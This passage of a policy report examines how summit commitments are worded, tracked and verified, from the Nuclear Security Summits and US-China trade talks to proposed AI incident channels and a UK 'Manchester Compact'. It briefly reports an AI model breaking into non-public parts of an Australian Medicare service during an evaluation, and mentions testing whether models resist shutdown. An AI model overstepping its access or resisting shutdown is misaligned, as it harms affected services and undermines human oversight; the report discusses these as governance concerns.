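A much larger set of promises comes from the Nuclear Security Summits, four meetings of leaders that Barack Obama started in 2010 and that ended in 2016. They aimed to keep terrorists from getting highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium, the materials needed for a nuclear bomb. Besides agreeing a joint communiqué, governments brought national pledges, called "house gifts". From 2012, groups of countries also made joint pledges, called "gift baskets". Governments reported on their progress at the next summit, so the summit served as a deadline for each pledge and the reports gave a simple basis for verification.

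Governments had completed about 60 percent of their 2010 national pledges after one year, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (2015). In *The Nuclear Security Summit*, Cann, Davenport and Balza (2012) found that governments had completed about 80 percent of more than 60 pledges by February 2012. They didn't try to score the communiqué because phrases such as "as appropriate" made it too vague.

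Countries had fulfilled some of the pledges in the 80 percent before the 2010 summit. Britain pledged to ratify a treaty against nuclear terrorism that it had already ratified seven months earlier, and Chile's HEU had left the country before the leaders met. Belarus broke a promise to send all its HEU to Russia by 2012, but this isn't counted as a failure because the promise wasn't one of the summit's pledges.

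Totals for commitments across the whole summit series vary widely. *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018) gives more than 935 commitments by 53 countries. *Descending From the Summit* (Tobey, 2016) gives nearly 300 national commitments and nearly 50 joint ones. The larger total may count each joint pledge once for every country that signed it.

The best-known result is that the number of countries with weapons-usable material fell from a peak of more than 50, before 2010, to 22 in 2018. Tobey reports that 13 countries and Taiwan got rid of their highly enriched uranium during the summit years, which would account for at most half of that fall.

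Most of this evidence comes from the governments themselves. Kutchesfahani and colleagues relied mainly on national progress reports and sent their drafts to embassies for checking. Governments had rejected a common reporting form before the 2012 summit, so each could describe its successes at length and leave out a pledge it had dropped. The U.S.-Korea Institute at SAIS (2012) also noted the lack of a common format.

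Auditors provided an outside check on part of the work. In 2009 Obama had set a goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years, and GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2015) compared the US Energy Department's results with its targets:

| Activity | Target | Result by December 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or dispose of HEU and plutonium | 1,201 kg | More than 1,600 kg |
| Dilute HEU | 2,700 kg | About 4,900 kg |
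| Improve security at buildings | 43 | 32 |
| Convert foreign reactors to safer fuel | 34 | 23 |

The department met two of its four targets. The auditors also identified 11 foreign sites that American officials had not visited for over 20 years and that held more than 3,500 kilograms of HEU from the United States. A list of completed pledges would not make these facts obvious.

The summits do seem to have sped up the work. Tobey says that many projects were already being prepared before the first summit but still needed final approval, and leaders wanted something to announce. Gary Samore, who managed the summits in Obama's first term, called them "an action forcing event". Tobey adds that a country loses little by securing its own uranium, even if no other country does the same. In trade or arms control, acting alone can leave a country worse off. The summits are therefore good evidence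 that repeated deadlines can help governments finish undemanding work they already want to do, but much weaker evidence about promises that demand more of them.

Progress was slowing even before the summits ended. Seven countries gave up their weapons-usable material between 2012 and 2014, but only one did between 2014 and early 2016, according to ExchangeMonitor. Russia boycotted the last summit. Laura Holgate, who had been the chief American negotiator, wrote two years later in Kutchesfahani and colleagues' report that working-level officials often seemed to have forgotten their leaders' pledges.

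Countries not invited to the Nuclear Security Summits had little reason to take up their work. *The controversial legacy of the Nuclear Security Summit* (Matchett, 2018) reports that participants opened three major joint pledges to every member of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but only one attracted any country from outside the summits. The pledges also left a large gap in coverage. About 83 percent of the world's weapons-usable material is in military hands and outside international security arrangements, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report*.

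### What auditors found in the trade talks with China

The United States and China had working groups of the kind that summit texts often promise. Their trade ministers met every year in the Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade. In 2009 the two presidents established a broader Strategic and Economic Dialogue, which also covered trade and investment. Congress asked for a review of what China had promised in these talks and how well American agencies tracked those promises.

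GAO's *U.S.-China Trade* (2014) counted 298 Chinese commitments, 184 from the commission since 2004 and 114 from the dialogue and its predecessor since 2007. These commitments came from ministers and senior officials rather than leaders, but they show what happens when follow-up bodies exist for years.

Only 17 percent of the commission's commitments and 18 percent of the dialogue's, about 50 in all, had a stated date. Officials said they expected China to carry out many of the undated commitments by the next annual meeting. Agencies could name only one commitment tied to a commercial result such as sales.

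The commission had 16 working groups, some much more active than others. The intellectual property group met twice a year, while the steel group had met four times since 2005. Officials credited the intellectual property group with helping them track China's promises to stop government offices from using pirated software.

No single document recorded which commitments China had kept. One Commerce Department employee maintained a spreadsheet for personal use. Public information was scattered across nine reports, and when auditors looked up ten promises on software, they couldn't establish the status of most of them. A 2013 report said that officials could not verify whether Chinese provinces had finished replacing pirated software, but another report, published by the same office a month later, said the provinces had finished.

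The US Trade Representative's office objected that counting commitments can mislead because some matter far more than others. Officials also worried that publishing too much could weaken their position in continuing talks. Both are fair points. The auditors' review shows that regular meetings don't automatically produce a usable record. It can't show whether the working groups raised compliance, because the auditors didn't calculate how many promises China had kept.

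A country can meet its deadlines without achieving the larger aim, as China did when it tried to join an international agreement on government purchasing. In 2010 it promised a revised offer by July and delivered one. It also kept promises to submit better offers in 2011 and 2012, so a tracker that recorded only dates would have shown three successes. But American officials had concerns about each offer, partly because the offers left out too many state-owned companies, and China still hadn't joined by early 2014.

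The auditors later closed their recommendation for clearer reporting after the Trade Representative's office made changes. There was little time to see whether the changes worked, because in April 2017 Trump and Xi created a new economic dialogue that, according to GAO, appears to have taken over the work of both older bodies.

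## How can a summit text on AI risk be worded so that it is carried out?

Wording can't make a government keep a promise it finds too burdensome, and no feature of wording clearly raised the chance of action in the 20 cases. But drafters can still give officials a definite first task and make it easy to check later whether they did it. This table uses invented wording to illustrate five choices that drafters usually face.

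| Choice | Looser wording | Tighter wording | Evidence that the tighter wording helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic or office | "We will cooperate on testing AI" | "Our AI institutes will compare their tests" | Moderate, from several cases |
| Date for a final result or a first action | "We will agree on risk thresholds by 2030" | "Our institutes will publish draft thresholds by June 2027" | Fair for small steps |
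| General aim or metric | "We will test more models before release" | "We will test 80 percent of advanced models before release by 2028, up from 40 percent in 2026" | Good for checking, none for action |
| Report to the next summit or an outside body | "We will review progress when we next meet" | "The OECD will report on our progress each May" | Weak, from a few cases |
| Two fact sheets or one text | Each government describes the deal | Both governments publish the same words | Judgement only |

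### What each choice costs

The best offices to name in a summit text already exist and have other reasons to stay open. The nuclear risk centres could still carry a warning about hacking in 2016 because their staff were on duty anyway. A post that depends on one president is a much weaker choice. Neither the Geneva channel for AI talks nor the State Department post behind it survived the change of president. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed. Adding "or its successor" after an office's name protects the commitment if the office is reorganised, but not if a government wants to drop the subject.

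Naming one office also means leaving out others. In Geneva, China's science and industry ministries, planning commission and internet regulator had only supporting roles behind the foreign ministry, according to Geopolitechs. The foreign ministry has the authority to talk to Americans, but the other agencies probably know more about AI models. A text could name a lead office and require it to bring a technical office to the talks.

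A date for a first action works best when the responsible officials can meet it on their own. The US–China ministers' dialogue on hacking and the promise to join the Paris Agreement both met their deadlines. But officials can hold a first meeting and then stop, so the first action should produce something others can use, such as a draft or a list of contacts. A date for the final result makes the goal clear, but the technical problem may not be solved in time, as happened with the Seoul ministers' risk thresholds. A full date, such as "by 30 November", also avoids the ambiguity of September's "by November".

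A metric makes a promise much easier to check, but drafters have to choose the right one. Suppose government institutes test two of the eight advanced models released in 2026 and six of the 12 released in 2028. The share tested doubles from 25 to 50 percent, but the number of untested models released each year is still six. A government that wants to reduce that number has made no progress.

Governments also need to agree on which models the text covers. Before this September's US–China talks, the consultant Paul Triolo expected negotiators to start with basic terms such as the definition of a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Without a shared definition, each government could choose its own, as Mission Innovation's members did with their baselines.

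Reporting to the next summit gets leaders' attention, but only if there is a next summit and it covers the same subject. After the Nuclear Security Summits ended in 2016, leaders no longer met to receive the regular progress reports, and France, as host, moved the AI summits away from risk thresholds. A change of host affects an outside body less. The OECD kept working on the Hiroshima reporting framework under three G7 presidencies, but it doesn't check the reports, and China is not an OECD member. It would probably be best for an outside body to publish its report a month before each summit, so that leaders have to answer questions about it.

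Separate fact sheets let each government describe a deal in words that suit its own public, but they also let it announce things the other side has not agreed to. In May 2026 the White House said Trump and Xi had agreed that Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of removing North Korea's nuclear weapons. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* points out that Chinese statements affirmed neither.

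One agreed text would prevent this, but there is no good evidence that it makes governments more likely to act. Among the 18 promises old enough to judge, governments kept one of the three in paired fact sheets and nine of the 15 in joint texts. All three of the paired promises were between the United States and China, so the difference may have nothing to do with the format. A joint text also takes longer to negotiate, and a government may drop an item if it can't accept the other side's wording. The two governments could get most of the benefit by keeping separate fact sheets but agreeing on an identical paragraph, in both languages, for each promise.

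### The incident channel in three versions

The American wording of the September 2026 promise, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, says only that the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The three invented versions below add the missing details, and each keeps everything in the one before it.

Version 1 adds offices and a test:

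> The two countries will establish a channel for incidents involving artificial intelligence, which the United States also calls super intelligence. By 31 January 2027, each country will name a contact office that is open at all hours. The offices will hold a test call by 28 February 2027.

Version 2 adds a definition and a response time:

> Each side will use the channel to warn the other when an AI system operating from its territory accidentally breaks into computers in the other country and the break-in could cause serious harm or look like an attack. The other side's office will confirm receipt within one hour and give a first answer within 12 hours. A warning is not an admission of responsibility.

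Version 3 adds a time limit for warnings and a public record:

> Each side will send a warning within 12 hours of learning of an incident, with any known way to stop it. Each will arrange for its major developers to report incidents to its contact office within 12 hours. The offices will hold a test call every three months. At the presidents' next meeting, and no later than 31 December 2027, they will publish the number of test calls, the number answered within an hour and the number of warnings sent.

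Under version 3, China would hear about an American accident within 24 hours of the developer noticing it. If the developer took the 15 days that California law normally allows, the warning could take 15 and a half days.

In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, EconoTimes reports. The Australian government did not hear about the incident until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

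If the service had been Chinese, version 1 would have allowed American officials to call Beijing but not required them to. Version 2 would have required a call, because a break-in at a government health service could look like an attack even if it did no serious harm. But that duty would have had no effect until the company told the American government, and only version 3 deals with that delay.

### What each side might refuse

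The objections in this table are guesses, based mainly on what the two governments have said and done before.

| Clause | Who might refuse it, and why | What remains without it |
|---|---|---|
| Named offices | Either side, to keep its choice of ministry open | The test call, which still needs someone to answer |
| Definition of an incident | The United States, if it leaves out Chinese models that people run in other countries | A line that either side may use for anything it considers serious |
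| Response times | China, if officials need senior approval before they reply | Test calls, which show how fast each side really answers |
| Reports from developers | The United States, as a new burden on its companies | Voluntary reports and state laws |
| Number of warnings | Both, because it reveals accidents | The number of test calls |

The definition would probably be the hardest part to negotiate. Bessent wants each side to report incidents involving its own models, which could mean the models its companies developed or the models running on its territory. China has a strong reason to reject the first meaning, because its companies release many models that anyone can download. A Chinese company may not know that someone in Brazil is running its model, let alone that the model has broken into an American bank.

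The word "accidentally" is also a compromise. Without it, the clause would cover AI systems that the two countries' own spies use, and neither government would sign. But the word also excludes deliberate attacks by criminals, and it may lead a government that receives no warning about a break-in to conclude that the break-in was deliberate.

If only one addition survives the negotiations, it should probably be the date for a test call. To hold the call, each government has to choose an office, exchange contact details and find interpreters, but neither has to reveal anything about its models. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher cited by EconoTimes, similarly advises that cooperation could start with limited technical exchanges that give away nothing sensitive. A successful test doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer in a crisis, as the Pentagon found in 2023 when China's defence minister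 refused its call. But if the test fails, officials can fix the problem before they need the line.

Christopher LaRoche, also cited by EconoTimes, warns that without shared criteria for reporting, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Refusing the definition would do less damage than this suggests, because officials could still use a working line to ask what had happened. If the definition is refused, the presidents could leave the criteria to the two offices and set a date for a first draft.

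### Which AI promises can outsiders check?

| Promise | What a checker needs |
|---|---|
| Set up an AI institute, pass a law or publish safety frameworks | Public documents |
| Test every advanced model before release | Developers' records and staff |
| Limit the size of training runs | Access to data centres or their chips |
| Keep humans in control of military decisions | No reliable method exists |
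| Ensure that models do what their developers intend | No reliable method exists |

Public promises are the easiest to check but often the least demanding, because a government can publish the date of a test call or the budget of an institute without changing how anyone builds AI.

To check whether a company tested a model before release, someone has to see the test results and know which version the company released. A government institute with access to the company could check both and publish a yes-or-no answer without revealing the results. Other governments would then have to trust the institute or send their own experts.

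Limits on computing power are easier to check than most limits on AI, because large training runs need a great deal of equipment. Suppose governments agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ calculations. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and runs at 40 percent of that speed, does this many in 100 days:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹

Breaking the limit in 100 days would therefore take about 290,000 chips. At roughly one kilowatt each, they would use about 290 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites could probably spot a data centre of that size, but they couldn't show whether its chips were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. A developer could also spread the work over several sites or use half as many chips for twice as long.

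Someone has to inspect large-scale AI systems to check that a commitment on them is being kept. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, describes six layers of such checks. They include security features built into the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower protection. Much of the technology still needs to be built or tested against determined attempts to cheat.

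Combining several checks helps because one can catch what another misses. If three checks each have a 50 percent chance of detecting a secret training run, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is 12.5 percent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). In practice the failures may well be related, since a government that tampers with monitoring devices will probably also intimidate whistleblowers.

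Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also find that many of the ideal technical checks are not yet feasible. They argue that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace them. This makes verification largely a political problem of getting access, which proved difficult for biological weapons in the 1990s. Russia kept inspectors out of its military sites, and American drug companies resisted visits to protect their secrets. AI developers have at least as much to hide from competitors, so they may resist inspections too.

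Giving inspectors access would not be enough to verify human control of military decisions. They could see software that requires an officer's approval, but the military could change that setting the day after the inspection. Records of approvals are easy to forge, and even genuine ones don't show whether the officer thought about the decision.

The wording is also unsettled. Bessent described November's understanding between Trump and Xi in three ways in one interview, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes:

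- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

The first version would cover a program that chooses routes for supply trucks. The third would cover only the launch of a major operation, so an AI system could choose every target after that. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

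A joint text could at least settle on one of the three versions. It could also require each side to publish its rules on human approval and explain them to the other side's officers by a set date. Outsiders could check both steps, although published rules are only weak evidence of what happens in war.

### The case for vague wording

A precise text has no effect unless the leaders agree to it. At the November summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to work together on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). For now, both leaders may accept only a vague sentence about managing risks.

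Vague wording can also lead to more exact commitments later. Obama and Xi's 2013 sentence on HFCs had no date or amount, but three years later the Kigali Amendment had both. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States acknowledged the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China without saying that it agreed. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity, and it allowed the two countries to build relations despite disagreeing.

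Governments may still act on a commitment after its wording is weakened. A week before the Denver summit, G8 negotiators changed "legislation" on human cloning to "measures", but most members without a ban later passed one anyway.

Vagueness may be more useful than it appears from the record, which leaves out the precise drafts that nobody signed. If a precise text has a 20 percent chance of being signed and, once signed, a 50 percent chance of being kept, its overall chance of success is 10 percent. A vague text with a 90 percent chance of being signed could be the better choice even if it achieves only a quarter as much.

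A vague agreement could also become more useful after an accident. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), examines how a crisis could lead to global coordination. Officials who already know their counterparts would be better able to coordinate in a crisis, even if they had agreed on little beforehand.

But vague wording can also hide a disagreement that stops the work later. G20 governments have promised since 2009 to end "inefficient" fossil fuel subsidies and still haven't agreed on which subsidies are inefficient. Xi agreed to a formal group on HFCs, but Chinese negotiators opposed it within seven weeks, so even the successful example was delayed by two years.

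Being vague about the aim is usually safer than being vague about the next step. Leaders can promise to "reduce the risks from advanced AI" without settling what counts as an acceptable risk. If they also say who will meet, by what date and what officials will produce, work can start while they still disagree about what it should finally achieve. This is a judgement, because nobody has compared such promises with similar ones that were vague throughout.

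### The Manchester Compact

Britain could try this during its G20 presidency in 2027, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he first proposed a global agreement in September 2026, presenting Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) set out four "guardrails". These are still aims, without dates or named offices. The last two columns of this table suggest how drafters could turn them into promises.

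| Guardrail | Possible first step by the end of 2027 | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can step in when it goes wrong | AI institutes publish a shared test of whether a model resists being shut down | Read the test |
| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | Each member names an office to receive reports | Call the office |
| Independent experts can check that developers manage the risks | Each member lists the models that outside experts have tested | Ask the experts and the developers |
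| The public can be confident that AI is a force for good | Members agree on rules for keeping dangerous abilities from criminals | Read the rules |

The first guardrail is the most important and the hardest to promise. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter in which Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. A government could honestly promise to fund research, share tests and publish the failures, but not to guarantee that result.

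The fourth guardrail describes how the public should feel, so the Toronto researchers would probably not count it as a commitment. A government could raise public confidence through advertising without making AI any safer.

Britain already has a body with staff and money, the AI Security Institute. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, and it is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December. It runs the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, so it could do the same for the Compact. But China may not want a British security body to judge its companies. A secretariat with staff from several countries would be easier to accept but slower to set up.

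Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain has decided to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. That decision is harder to defend. Waiting could make the law fit better with other countries' rules. But if the negotiations stall, the law may stall too, and in the meantime Britain will be asking other countries to accept duties it has not imposed on its own developers.

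The largest obstacle is getting the right countries to sign. Krasodomski argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that Britain needs both the United States and China to join. The Greek news site Enikos relays a Politico report of American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight schedule in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* ("Coalition of the Willing" for AI, 2026).

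Britain could try to get both breadth and precision by splitting the Compact in two. All G20 members would sign a short declaration that humans must stay in control of AI, and a smaller group would add specific promises on incident reports and independent checks. The Nuclear Security Summits used joint pledges this way, and countries that were not ready could join later, but few did. With AI, the absence of some countries would matter more. A group without the United States and China could set up offices, publish tests and report on time, but most of the companies building the most advanced models would be outside it.
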